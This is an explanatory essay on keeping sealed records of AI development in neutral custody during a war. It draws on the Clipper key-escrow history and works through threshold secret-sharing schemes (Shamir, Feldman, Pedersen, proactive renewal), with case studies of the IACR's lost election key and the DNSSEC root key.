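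The legal challenges probably mattered less. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code was protected speech, which threatened the export controls behind the policy, but a court in Washington dismissed a similar case. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that court rulings had been the main cause, but McConnell recalled that briefings to senior officials had never treated the cases as important.

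Members of Congress introduced bills to promote key escrow and bills to free encryption from controls, but none passed. Abroad, France supported the American approach, but in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it. Without a common international system, the companies' fears about exports became harder to dismiss.

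Jarvis and Martin's evidence is limited because only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to speak, and some of those may have been defending their own records more than two decades later. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, said that nobody had looked closely at industry's claims about foreign buyers. Blaze gives a simpler economic explanation, that Clipper required expensive hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. He thinks his own attack may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would have failed anyway.

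Industry's commercial argument was still partly about trust, because companies expected to lose foreign customers who would not leave their keys with American agencies. NIST had told the Senate that the most likely foreign government buyers were countries that could not develop good encryption themselves and did not see the United States as a primary threat. A state at war could not see the agencies of its enemy or its enemy's allies that way.

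### Access systems as targets

While the administration was promoting key recovery, 11 cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, examined the general idea in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They warned of substantial sacrifices in security and much higher costs for users, and thought that building the infrastructure securely was far beyond the field's competence at the time. The 1998 edition, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, stressed the risks of key recovery "on the scale desired by law enforcement" and put the burden of proof on its advocates.

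All 11 returned to the subject with four new co-authors in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after officials renewed their demands for access to encrypted data. They argued that such access would introduce unanticipated security flaws that would be hard to detect. They also asked who would govern a system that many countries used, a question that any international records escrow would have to answer. They advised legislators to reject a return to the "failed cryptography control policy of the 1990s", according to an extract published by Statewatch.

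Later intrusions strengthened their warnings. In 2024 American investigators found that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telecommunications companies. That November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Press reports said the hackers had reached the systems that companies use to carry out wiretaps.

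The intrusions show that a foreign intelligence service may target the systems a government uses for lawful access, since these reveal whom the government is watching and what it has collected. A sealed archive of a rival's AI development would be at least as attractive a target. But the breached systems ran on working telephone networks and were not key escrows, so the intrusions provide little evidence about whether a spy could steal a key component from an offline safe.

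### What carries over to AI records

Some objections to Clipper came from how often the police would use it. Denning and Smid count 37 states whose own laws allowed wiretaps, in addition to the federal government. Blaze cites an official total of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010. If a fraction of these had involved escrowed keys, the escrow agents would have handled requests routinely and might have accepted a false certificate. Custodians of AI records might receive one request in a decade, and could spend weeks checking it with both former enemies present.

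The demand for fast access was another problem. The government planned to replace the couriers with electronic links, so that police could start decrypting within two hours of presenting a valid certificate. The agents would then have had to keep their key components on networked computers, with a permanent route for sending them out. After a war, a delay of a few weeks would rarely matter, so the custodians could keep their shares offline and deliver them by hand, as the Clipper agents did at first.

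The police also needed secrecy, since a suspect who knew about a wiretap would stop talking. So the person with the most reason to object to a misuse of the key would not know about it. A depositor, by contrast, would know when custodians were officially opening its records and could send observers. But it might never find out if a spy copied the key shares and decrypted a stolen copy of the archive.

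A sealed archive would also avoid much of Clipper's technical difficulty. Clipper's designers had to fit an access mechanism into live telephone calls without slowing them down, and later proposals would have extended it to much ordinary software. An archive involves only a few states and a fixed set of files. An honest depositor also wants the system to work, but a dishonest one can leave its forbidden run out of the archive, just as a criminal could have bought a telephone without a Clipper chip.

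Theft is a more serious danger for AI records than it was for Clipper. A stolen unit key would have exposed the calls of one telephone, while stolen keys to an AI archive could give an enemy the weights of a state's most advanced models during a war. Custodians would have far fewer keys to guard, but an intelligence service could justify spending much more to get them.

All of Froomkin's complaints about the release rules apply here. If the government that hosts an archive can rewrite the rules alone, the depositor is relying on that government's goodwill. The parties would need to set the rules in a treaty that no custodian could amend, and agree in advance on what a custodian would owe for a leak. Money would be poor compensation for a stolen model, so the depositor would still have to choose its custodians carefully.

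Both of Clipper's agents were under the US government's authority, so it could count on them to hand over their key components. But custodians independent enough for two enemies to trust might refuse. If rebuilding the key takes every component, one refusal or one set of destroyed disks would leave the records permanently sealed. The enemies would therefore need to divide the key so that it can be rebuilt even when a holder is missing.

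## How does secret sharing divide a key among custodians?

Cryptographers solved the problem of the missing holder with secret sharing in 1979, 14 years before Clipper. A depositor can divide a key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it, but any two who pool their shares learn nothing about it.

Padlocks can also divide access among custodians, but they are impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every possible group of five, the cabinet needs a lock that none of those five can open but each of the other six can. This requires 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme uses points on a curve instead of locks.

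### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. For a threshold of three, the depositor picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each custodian a different point elsewhere on it. Any three custodians can work out the parabola and recover the secret from where it crosses the axis. For a threshold of t, the depositor uses a polynomial of degree t − 1.

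All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means dividing each result by the prime and keeping only the remainder. Take 101 as the prime and 42 as the secret. The depositor picks two more numbers at random between 0 and 100, say 7 and 15, and forms

$$f(x) = 42 + 7x + 15x^2 \pmod{101}.$$

Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on.

| Custodian | Value of 42 + 7x + 15x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 101) |
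|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 116 | 15 |
| 3 | 198 | 97 |
| 4 | 310 | 7 |
| 5 | 452 | 48 |

To rebuild the secret, three custodians multiply their shares by fixed weights and add the results, a method called Lagrange interpolation. The weight of custodian i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other custodians j who are present. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 meet, custodian 1's weight is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3, and the other two weights are −3 and 1. They calculate

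$$3 \cdot 64 - 3 \cdot 15 + 97 = 244,$$

and 244 leaves a remainder of 42. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 would use the weights 10, −15 and 6. They would get 1,153, which also leaves 42.

If a spy steals the shares of custodians 1 and 2, which are 64 and 15, she can work out that the secret is 3·64 − 3·15 plus custodian 3's share, modulo 101. This simplifies to 46 plus the missing share, modulo 101. If that share is 97, the secret is 42, and if it is 98, the secret is 43. Each of the 101 possible shares gives a different secret, and because the depositor chose the parabola at random, the spy has no reason to prefer any of them.

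In ordinary arithmetic, a share would leak information about the secret. Custodian 2's share would be 42 + 2·7 + 4·15 = 116, and since the last two terms are always even, an even share would reveal that the secret was even. The remainder after dividing by 101, which is 15, does not reveal this. For a real 256-bit key the prime is larger than 2^256, and two stolen shares leave all 2^256 keys equally likely, however much computing power the spy has.

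Secret sharing also removes most of the risk of loss that came with Clipper's split. If each holder again has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its share and a 5 per cent chance of losing it, five custodians with a threshold of three would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of leaking the key and the same chance of losing it. With two components that are both required, the chance of a leak is 0.25 per cent and the chance of loss is 9.75 per cent.

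G. R. Blakley independently published a different scheme in the same year. With a threshold of three, each of his shares is a plane in space, and the secret is a coordinate of the point where three planes meet. Shamir considered Blakley's scheme somewhat less efficient than his own, and most of the later tools needed for custody build on Shamir's curves.

### Sharing the key instead of the records

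A depositor could treat the records themselves as the secret and split them into shares, but each share would be as long as the records. If the third share needed to recover the secret were shorter, it would have fewer possible values than the secret, so someone holding the other two could rule out some secrets. Sharing 400 TB of records among seven custodians would require giving each of them 400 TB, or 2,800 TB in all.

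If the depositor encrypts the records first and splits only the 256-bit key, each of the seven shares takes up about 32 bytes. The depositor can then store any number of copies of the ciphertext anywhere, including with people who hold no share. Three copies would take up 1,200 TB, and inspectors would need only one to survive.

The difference grows when custodians renew their shares, as they would have to in a long war. In the usual method, described below, each of seven custodians sends each of the other six a number as long as the secret. Each renewal therefore takes 42 messages, which total 1,344 bytes for a key but would total 16,800 TB for the records.

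The shares stay small even if every record has its own key. Two hundred snapshots and three years of weekly logs would need 356 keys, and each custodian's shares would total about 11 kilobytes.

Some archive designers have nevertheless split the data itself into shares. Wong, Wang and Wing (2002) did so in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*, partly to avoid managing keys, and called it a radical departure from what Blakley and Shamir had in mind. Storer, Greenan and colleagues (2006) built *POTSHARDS*, a system that spreads shares of files across separate archives without encryption, and showed that it could recover from the loss of an entire archive. It stored and retrieved data at 2.5 to 5 megabytes a second. At that rate, 400 TB would take two and a half to five years. Modern equipment would be much faster, but the volume of data would still be a burden.

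If a depositor splits the data itself into shares, its secrecy does not depend on a cipher. If the depositor splits only the key, someone who breaks the cipher can read a stolen copy of the encrypted data without any shares. Splitting only the key is probably still reasonable for very large records, if the cipher can remain secure for as long as the records must stay secret.

### Checking the shares on the day of the deposit

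Shamir's scheme works only if the dealer, the party that creates the shares, is honest. In wartime custody the dealer would normally be the depositor, which may have something to hide. It could give custodian 3 the number 96 instead of 97, and nobody would notice until the opening. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 would then calculate 41, while custodians 3, 4 and 5 would calculate 32. Neither number would open the archive, and the depositor could accuse custodian 3 of changing its share.

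A dishonest custodian could cause the same confusion by submitting a false share when the records are opened. *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) addressed both problems by letting each holder check its share without communicating with anyone else.

The dealer publishes the numbers that define the curve in disguise, as powers of some base modulo a second, larger prime. Raising a number to a power is easy, but with large enough primes nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the power from the result. Cryptographers call this the discrete logarithm problem. For the example, take 8 as the base and 607 as the prime. The powers of 8 modulo 607 repeat every 101 steps, so the exponents follow the same arithmetic as the shares. The depositor publishes three numbers:

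$$8^{42} = 201, \qquad 8^{7} = 574, \qquad 8^{15} = 214 \pmod{607}.$$

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Custodian 1's share should be 42 + 7 + 15, so the custodian multiplies the three published numbers and gets 311. It then raises 8 to its share, 64, and also gets 311. If the depositor had given it 65, the second result would have been 60, and the custodian would have refused the deposit. Every other custodian i makes a similar check, but raises the second published number to the power i and the third to the power i² before multiplying.

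The dealer has to supply only a few extra numbers for the custodians to check that their shares are consistent with one another. This check prevents a depositor from arranging in advance for the key to be unrecoverable, and it exposes any custodian that submits a false share at the opening. Other versions let outsiders check the shares too.

Feldman's method is risky for records that must stay secret for a long time, because the key could eventually be recovered from the published numbers. In the example, anyone could find the secret by trying all 101 exponents. The much larger primes used in practice make this search infeasible today, but a large quantum computer could recover the key by solving the discrete logarithm problem, perhaps decades after the deposit.

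*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) removes this danger by having the dealer publish $g^s h^t$ instead of $g^s$ for a secret s, where t is a second random number and nobody knows which power of g equals h. Every possible secret matches the published value for some t, so the value reveals nothing about s, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Each custodian receives two numbers instead of one, which doubles the length of its share.

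In exchange, a dealer who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could hand out inconsistent shares without being caught. Pedersen shows that no scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can provide both perfect secrecy and perfect protection against a cheating dealer. If even an all-powerful dealer could not cheat, two custodians with unlimited computing power could try every value for a third share, keep one that passed the check, and combine it with their own shares to get the secret.

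Pedersen's version looks like the better choice for wartime custody. To cheat under it, a dishonest depositor would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem by the day of the deposit. Under Feldman's version, a spy could use the published numbers to work on that problem for as long as the records mattered.

### A key that nobody has ever known

So far the depositor creates the key and therefore knows it. This is a risk even though the depositor also has the records, because a spy in its offices could copy a 32-byte key far more easily than 400 TB of records, and then use the key to decrypt ciphertext stolen abroad. If the depositor used a new key each week, it would also have to deliver new shares to every custodian throughout the war.

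The custodians can instead create the key themselves, without a dealer. In the method Pedersen describes, each custodian picks a random number and splits it into shares for all the custodians, using the checks above and signing every share it sends. Each custodian then adds up the shares it holds. Adding the curves also adds the values where they cross the axis, so these sums are shares of the total of the random numbers. If the five custodians pick 20, 70, 53, 11 and 90, the total is 244, and the joint secret is 244 modulo 101, which is 42.

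As long as at least one custodian chose its number at random and fewer than three are colluding, the total of the custodians' numbers is random and unknown to everyone. A custodian that receives a bad share can publish it with the sender's signature as proof.

The custodians also produce a public key, which in the example is 8^42 = 201. The depositor can encrypt with it but can't decrypt. Each week the depositor would encrypt the new records under a fresh file key, encrypt that file key with the public key, and erase the unencrypted copy. It could keep making deposits without contacting the custodians, and a spy who later searched its offices would find no key to the earlier deposits.

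### Opening one record without rebuilding the key

If three custodians rebuilt the private key to open snapshot 57, anyone who saw the key could open everything else in the archive. Threshold decryption avoids this because the custodians use their shares separately, so the key is never rebuilt.

A depositor can lock a file key with ElGamal encryption, a public-key method from the 1980s. If the file key is 100, the depositor picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 8^5 = 597 and 201^5 = 343 modulo 607. It then disguises the file key by multiplying it by 343, which gives 308 modulo 607, and stores 597 and 308 with the encrypted record.

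To remove the disguise, the custodians need 597^42, which is again 343. But nobody knows the 42. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 therefore each raise 597 to the power of their own share, and get 342, 537 and 137. They combine these results using the weights from before, this time as exponents:

$$342^{3} \cdot 537^{-3} \cdot 137 = 343 \pmod{607}.$$

Dividing 308 by 343 modulo 607 recovers the file key, 100. No custodian has revealed its share, and the private key has never existed in one place. The custodians can therefore reuse the same shares for the next record. *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem* (Pedersen, 1992) also notes this advantage.

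The custodians enter one record's disguised key, and the process yields only that record's key, so a premature opening exposes only the records that at least three custodians agreed to decrypt. The custodians could send the key straight to a trusted cluster so that no inspector saw it either.

Threshold decryption may not be essential. A depositor could get much the same protection by using Shamir's original scheme to split a separate key for each record, since rebuilding one key would open only that record. The depositor would have to send custodians new shares for every record, but would avoid ElGamal, which a large quantum computer could break.

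### Renewing the shares during a long war

A spy who cannot steal the shares of three custodians in one night may manage it over five years. In the scheme from *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995), the custodians regularly replace their shares while the secret stays the same. If they do so every week, the spy has one week to steal enough shares instead of five years.

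The custodians add a second random curve that equals zero at x = 0, which changes every share but not the secret. If they add 20x + 50x² to the curve in the example, the five shares change from 64, 15, 97, 7 and 48 to 33, 53, 1, 79 and 85. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 now calculate 3·33 − 3·53 + 1 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. A spy who stole 64 and 15 before the change and 1 after it would calculate 148, which is 47 modulo 101, and would learn nothing from this wrong key.

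No single custodian may know the added curve, because it could then convert old shares into new ones. Each custodian therefore creates its own curve through zero, sends every other custodian a point on it, and adds up the points it receives. A custodian might try to ruin the key by sending points on a curve that does not pass through zero, but the others would detect this with Feldman's check.

A similar method replaces a lost share. Suppose fire destroys custodian 4's safe. The others alter their shares by adding random curves that equal zero at x = 4, then send the altered shares to custodian 4. From these, custodian 4 can work out the combined curve's value at 4, which is its old share, 7. The random curves have changed the values everywhere else, so custodian 4 learns nothing about the secret or the others' shares. Without such repairs, small accidents could eventually destroy so many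 shares that the secret could not be recovered.

These protections hold only if the spy controls fewer than half the custodians in any one period. A custodian she controls during a renewal counts as compromised in both the period before it and the period after. The scheme by Herzberg and colleagues also requires a common clock and a channel that reaches everyone at once, which custodians might not have in a war. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a version for networks where messages may arrive late, and it withstands some attacks that work by delaying them.

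Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Announcement*, consider how to renew shares when most of the holders may be dishonest. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* addresses verifiable sharing under the same condition and includes ways to renew shares and add holders. Schemes usually require an honest majority because it can guarantee that the process finishes. Without one, a dishonest custodian may be able to stop the process, even if it can't learn the key.

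Five custodians of AI records could renew their shares every three months with 20 courier deliveries, and would not need weekly renewals over a network. A shorter interval would not necessarily be safer, because each renewal would require opening the safes and handling the shares.

### Replacing a custodian

Renewal keeps the same custodians and threshold, so it is not enough when a neutral custodian enters the war or a government closes the office that holds its share. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, showed how the existing holders can pass a secret to a new group without rebuilding it, and can change the threshold if they wish. They mention the United Nations, whose membership has grown several times over, so any fixed set of shares would have gone out of date.

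Each of three old custodians treats its own share as a secret and shares it with the new group. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 hand over to a group with a threshold of two, so that each of them needs only a straight line. They choose 64 + 10x, 15 + 5x and 97 + 30x. New custodian 1 receives the values at x = 1, which are 74, 20 and 26 modulo 101, and combines them with the old weights:

$$3 \cdot 74 - 3 \cdot 20 + 26 = 188 = 87 \pmod{101}.$$

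New custodian 2 receives 84, 25 and 56 and gets 31 in the same way. With a threshold of two, new custodians 1 and 2 have weights 2 and −1. Together they can calculate 2·87 − 31 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101.

Only three of the five old custodians have to take part in the handover, so one that has joined the war cannot block it. The depositor does not have to take part either, which matters because the government that deposited the records may no longer exist after a war. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* (Wong and Wing, 2001) presents a version designed for cases in which the original dealer may no longer be available.

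A dishonest old custodian could sabotage the handover by sharing a random number in place of its real share. Wong and colleagues point out that Feldman's check would not catch this, because the pieces of the random number would be consistent with one another. In their solution, the old custodians also pass on the disguised secret, 201 in the example. The new custodians check that the disguised versions of the three old shares combine to give that number.

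They can tell in this way that somebody cheated, but not who, so they have to start again with a different group of three. If two of the five old custodians are dishonest, only one of the ten possible groups is entirely honest, so the handover could fail nine times before it worked. Wong and colleagues also assume that all the new custodians are honest, which parties to a treaty could not take for granted.

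The old shares remain dangerous after a handover because any three of them can still reconstruct the key. Desmedt and Jajodia calculate that at least n − t + 1 of the old holders must erase their shares, which is three holders in a three-of-five scheme. A custodian that joins the war and keeps its share therefore does no harm if three of the others destroy theirs. Wong and colleagues prove that old and new shares cannot be combined, so a spy with two of the five old shares and one of the new pair would still know nothing about the key.

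### How mature the tools are

Shamir's scheme is simple enough to check by hand, and cryptographers have studied it for nearly 50 years. Methods for renewing shares have a weaker record. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing schemes that combined renewal with verification, and proposed changes to resist them. Negotiators could rely on the basic scheme now, but they would want independent experts to examine any particular renewal scheme.

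Official standards are still some way off. NIST, which was one of Clipper's two escrow agents, published its first report on threshold schemes in March 2019 and issued a public call for designs in January 2026. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) is meant to collect reference material that may support later recommendations, and does not itself set a standard. Each full submission must include a technical specification, open-source code, a report on experiments and notes on patents. Experts will then examine the submissions in public.

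The call covers key generation and decryption by several parties, including versions meant to resist quantum computers. Submitters must prove that their threshold schemes are secure against participants who actively cheat. They only have to discuss possible mechanisms for renewing shares or recovering from a break-in.

Teams had to present a preview before they could submit a full design. NIST lists 26 previews in the first round of 2026, 10 in the July round and 24 in the round that ended on 13 October. Forty of the 60 include digital signatures, which are not the tool custodians need most. Seven include public-key encryption, and one, PiVer, is devoted to verifiable secret sharing. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full submissions only after the third round.

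A rival of the United States might hesitate to adopt methods chosen by an American agency. But it would have less reason to be suspicious than Clipper's critics had, because the code will be public and the rival's own cryptographers can test it.

### What custodians could still do

Any three of the five custodians can open the records at any time, because the mathematics does not depend on whether the war has ended or the release rule has been satisfied. If the three meet privately, the depositor may never find out. If three custodians refuse to cooperate when the records are due for release, the other two cannot force them to, and the records stay sealed. Shamir recommended threshold schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but these schemes help only while enough of those individuals keep their promises.

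A custodian can't prove that it has erased its old share, because it could have made a copy before burning the disk in front of witnesses. Renewing the shares therefore protects against thieves as long as enough custodians are honest and careful, but it offers little protection if three custodians secretly keep their old shares and use them together years later.

The checks on the shares cannot show whether the shared key opens the archive or whether the records are genuine. A depositor could encrypt the archive with the number 43 and then correctly share the number 42, or use the right key to encrypt a forged transcript. Before accepting a deposit, the custodians could pick a few records at random and have a trusted cluster open them. This would probably expose a wrong key, but a good forgery might pass.

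How high the parties should set the threshold depends on who the custodians are and whose side they might take.

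## Who should be able to open the records, and how many must agree?

Suppose a depositor splits its key among n custodians so that any t of them can rebuild it. Anyone who collects t shares can open the records early. If n − t + 1 shares are lost, fewer than t remain and the records can never be opened. Raising t by one means that early opening takes one more share and permanent loss takes one fewer. While a custodian refuses to use its share, the effect is the same as if the share were lost.

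### Setting the threshold

As an illustration, give each of seven custodians a 10 per cent chance of leaking its share during the war and a 10 per cent chance of losing it, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them leak is

$$\binom{7}{k} \cdot 0.1^k \cdot 0.9^{7-k},$$

where the first term counts the possible groups of k custodians. For four leaks this is 35 × 0.0001 × 0.729, or about 0.26 per cent. Adding the chances of five, six and seven leaks gives 0.27 per cent, which is the risk of early opening with a threshold of four. Permanent loss also takes four shares at that threshold (7 − 4 + 1), so it is equally likely.

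| Custodians who must agree | Chance of early opening | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

If all seven must agree, the parties will more likely than not lose the records. Requiring five instead of four lowers the risk of early opening by about a quarter of a percentage point but raises the risk of loss by nine times as much. That makes sense only for parties that consider an early opening more than nine times as harmful as a loss. A depositor that fears handing its enemy a working model in the middle of a war may well think so, but the enemy, which wants the evidence, probably won't. A depositor that intends to cheat will also argue for a high threshold, since it would benefit from losing the records.

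Adding custodians can lower both the risk of collusion and the risk that too many are absent. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), the internet pioneer Steve Crocker raised this point about the seven people who guard the backup of a key that secures the internet's address system. He suggested working backwards from targets, such as a chance of collusion below one in a million and a chance of too many absences below one in a thousand. He had once tried this for a simple threshold scheme and found that the numbers had to be "enormously bigger". With the 10 per cent risks used here, meeting both targets requires at least 16 custodians and a threshold of ten.

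Crocker also pointed out that there is some data from experience on how often key holders go missing, but none on how often they conspire. The 10 per cent figures are equally invented, so they are useful for comparing thresholds but not for forecasting.

### Custodians who act together

The table assumes that the custodians fail independently. If four of the seven belong to one alliance and follow its leader, that leader can decide alone to open a 4-of-7 escrow. If the leader has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the risk of early opening is at least 10 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The same four could also keep the records sealed, because the other three could not reach the threshold. With a threshold of five, the alliance would need one outsider's help to open the records, but any three of its members could still block an opening.

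Negotiators therefore have to count how many custodians belong to each bloc, as well as the total. A bloc can neither open the records nor block their opening on its own if it has at most t − 1 and at most n − t members. In a 4-of-7 escrow, the limit is three members. The parties could give three seats to states friendly to belligerent A, three to states friendly to belligerent B, and one to a state close to neither. But that last state would decide every disputed case, and both sides would direct their threats and bribes at it.

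For the same reason, a longer list of custodians can seem safer than it is. Nine independent custodians with a threshold of five have a 0.09 per cent chance of leaking the key. If they form three blocs of three whose members act together, any two blocs can open the records. The arrangement is then no safer than a 2-of-3 escrow, and the chance of early opening is 2.8 per cent if each bloc has a 10 per cent risk. Custodians with no political ties can still fail together, for instance if they store their shares on the same faulty equipment.

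### The cryptographers who lost their election

Experts can underestimate the risk of loss too. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the leading society of academic cryptographers, held an election from 17 October to 16 November 2025 using Helios, an open-source system that encrypts every vote. Three trustees each held a private key, and Helios could decrypt the result only if all three took part. The IACR wanted to prevent any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, it had considered collusion a far greater risk than locking itself out.

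Two trustees supplied their part of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. Yung was a leading expert on the subject who had co-written the 1995 scheme for renewing shares and an attack on Clipper. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in an announcement that Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*. Nobody could recover the result without his key, so the association voided the vote.

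As Turner recounts in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, the IACR reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association also promised clearer written procedures and lowered the threshold to two of three trustees.

If each trustee has a 10 per cent chance of losing a key, a rule that requires all three keys fails 27 per cent of the time, and one that requires any two fails 2.8 per cent of the time. But if each key also has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that enough leak to expose the votes rises from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. One reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked how a rule designed to stop two trustees from colluding could now let any two decrypt the votes. Another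 proposed requiring three keys of five, which would still stop any two trustees and, on the same assumptions, bring both risks down to 0.9 per cent, though the IACR would have had to find two more trustees.

The IACR could repeat its election in a month, but a state cannot repeat the war years of its AI development. The IACR's members also had little reason to doubt Yung's explanation, since a trustee does not know the result before the count, whereas a government that broke an AI agreement knows what its sealed records contain. Helios publicly lists which trustees have supplied their part, and custodians of AI records could do the same, but the list would not show whether a missing share was lost or withheld.

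### The internet's root key

A longer-running case comes from the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as those ending in .com, into the addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check, through a chain of digital signatures, that nobody has altered an answer. The chain begins with one key, the root key signing key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages it as a team within ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names.

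Before the system started, the US government considered dividing the signing key among several operators, an option set out in *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*. In the system IANA runs today, four tamper-resistant devices, two in Virginia and two in California, each contain the whole key. At each site, seven outsiders from the technical community, called crypto officers, control access to the devices, and three of them must be present before staff can switch one on.

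Seven other volunteers, called recovery key share holders, each have a smart card with a share of the key that decrypts the backups. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the threshold at five of the seven shares. It bars anyone affiliated with ICANN, the company that operates IANA, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone, from holding a share. Kim Davies, who heads IANA, gave the threshold as four in the 2021 workshop, but he probably misspoke, because the policy's change log since 2018 lists no change to the threshold.

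The current holders, listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, come from six countries: New Zealand, Czechia, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States, which has two. They are private volunteers and do not represent governments. If they did, one side of a conflict between the United States and China could reach the threshold of five, because four holders are citizens of NATO countries and a fifth comes from New Zealand, a close American partner. All the backups are in the United States.

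The holders' routine duties would suit custodians of AI records. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* recommends keeping the card in a bank's safe deposit box. Once a year, each holder sends IANA a photograph of the card with a secret phrase that IANA has just supplied, which shows the picture is new. A photograph doesn't show the card works, so holders must also bring it in every five years for testing or updating, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. They must be able to travel to an emergency ceremony at 48 to 72 hours' notice, and when they retire they hand over to a successor in person. IANA keeps a pool of vetted replacements, currently 12 people.

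Holders drop out even in peacetime. Three of the original seven from 2010 still serve. If the other four had left without passing on their shares, the remaining three would be two short of the five needed.

One of those four, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. IANA had no emergency contact for him and found his relatives through their interviews with the press. Kaminsky had kept the location of his card secret, even from his family, as his role required. They worked out that it was probably in a bank in New York, although he had lived in San Francisco. Settling his estate and getting access to his safe deposit box took many months. His family then flew to New York, had the bank drill the box open, and found the card in the sealed bag that IANA had given him 11 years earlier. Davies collected the card and put it in a safe at ICANN's office to wait for a new holder.

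IANA did not strictly need the card, since the other six holders were enough. But issuing new shares would have required all the holders to travel during a pandemic. Crocker suggested that holders record where they keep their shares and split that record among several people. If a holder died, a group of them could then find the share, but none of them alone would know where it was.

The controls on everyday use of the key failed more easily. In February 2020 a lock failed at one of the sites, and workers spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe, as Kühne describes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Then the pandemic stopped the crypto officers from travelling. In *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, ICANN admitted that spreading the roles around the world, which normally reduces risk, had become a serious obstacle.

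Four officers each handed their credentials to a different IANA staff member. Three sets were enough to use the key, so IANA could have acted without any outsider at that ceremony. When IANA first proposed the idea, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. IANA streamed the event, had the officers watch remotely, and signed nine months of material instead of the usual three so that it would not have to do this again soon. Its custody of the key has since continued to pass its audits without exceptions, 16 in a row by IANA's count (2026).

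IANA could get around the three-officer rule because it depends on locks in IANA's own buildings. The officers carry physical keys to deposit boxes there, and the boxes hold the cards that activate the devices. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) permits staff to drill the boxes in an emergency. The cards' PIN would not stop them, because the policy sets the same PIN for every card and publishes it. IANA cannot get around the recovery threshold this way, because the shares are in banks around the world. AI custodians would need that stronger separation, so that no party could open everyone else's safe.

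IANA has never had to use the recovery shares, so its experience doesn't show whether five holders would arrive in time. Davies questioned whether the shares were useful, because the backups are in the same buildings as the devices they are meant to replace. If the shares failed, staff could create a new root key, and they change the key periodically anyway. The present one took over on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Custodians who lost the key to the records of a past training run could not recover this way, because a new key would not open records sealed with the old one.

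### Three release rules for two enemies

A simple threshold gives every custodian the same power. In wartime custody, the two belligerents have far more at stake than the others, and the release rule must specify what each of them may do alone. Suppose A has deposited its records and six neutral custodians are available.

One option is to require the consent of both A and B. The parties split the key into two components, as Clipper's designers did, and each side keeps one. No neutral can then betray A, which may persuade a nervous government to deposit its records. But if A broke the agreement, it will refuse, and the records will stay sealed in the case for which the parties created them. And if A is innocent and wants to open its own records to clear its name, B can refuse and keep accusing it.

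Letting any four of the six neutrals open the records removes both vetoes. If each share independently has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed early and a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of early opening is 0.13 per cent and the chance of permanent loss is 1.6 per cent. These figures exclude deliberate attempts to open the records or keep them closed. B could threaten to cut off a neutral's trade, or could invade it and seize its share. If A were guilty, it could keep the records closed by winning over only three neutrals. The neutrals might also want to look at A's models.

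A compromise is to require the belligerent making the request and four of the six neutrals to agree. Either A or B could then ask to open A's records, and neither could block the other's request.

| Release rule | Smallest groups that can open | Smallest groups that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Both belligerents consent | A and B | A alone, or B alone |
| Four of six neutrals decide | Any four neutrals | Any three neutrals |
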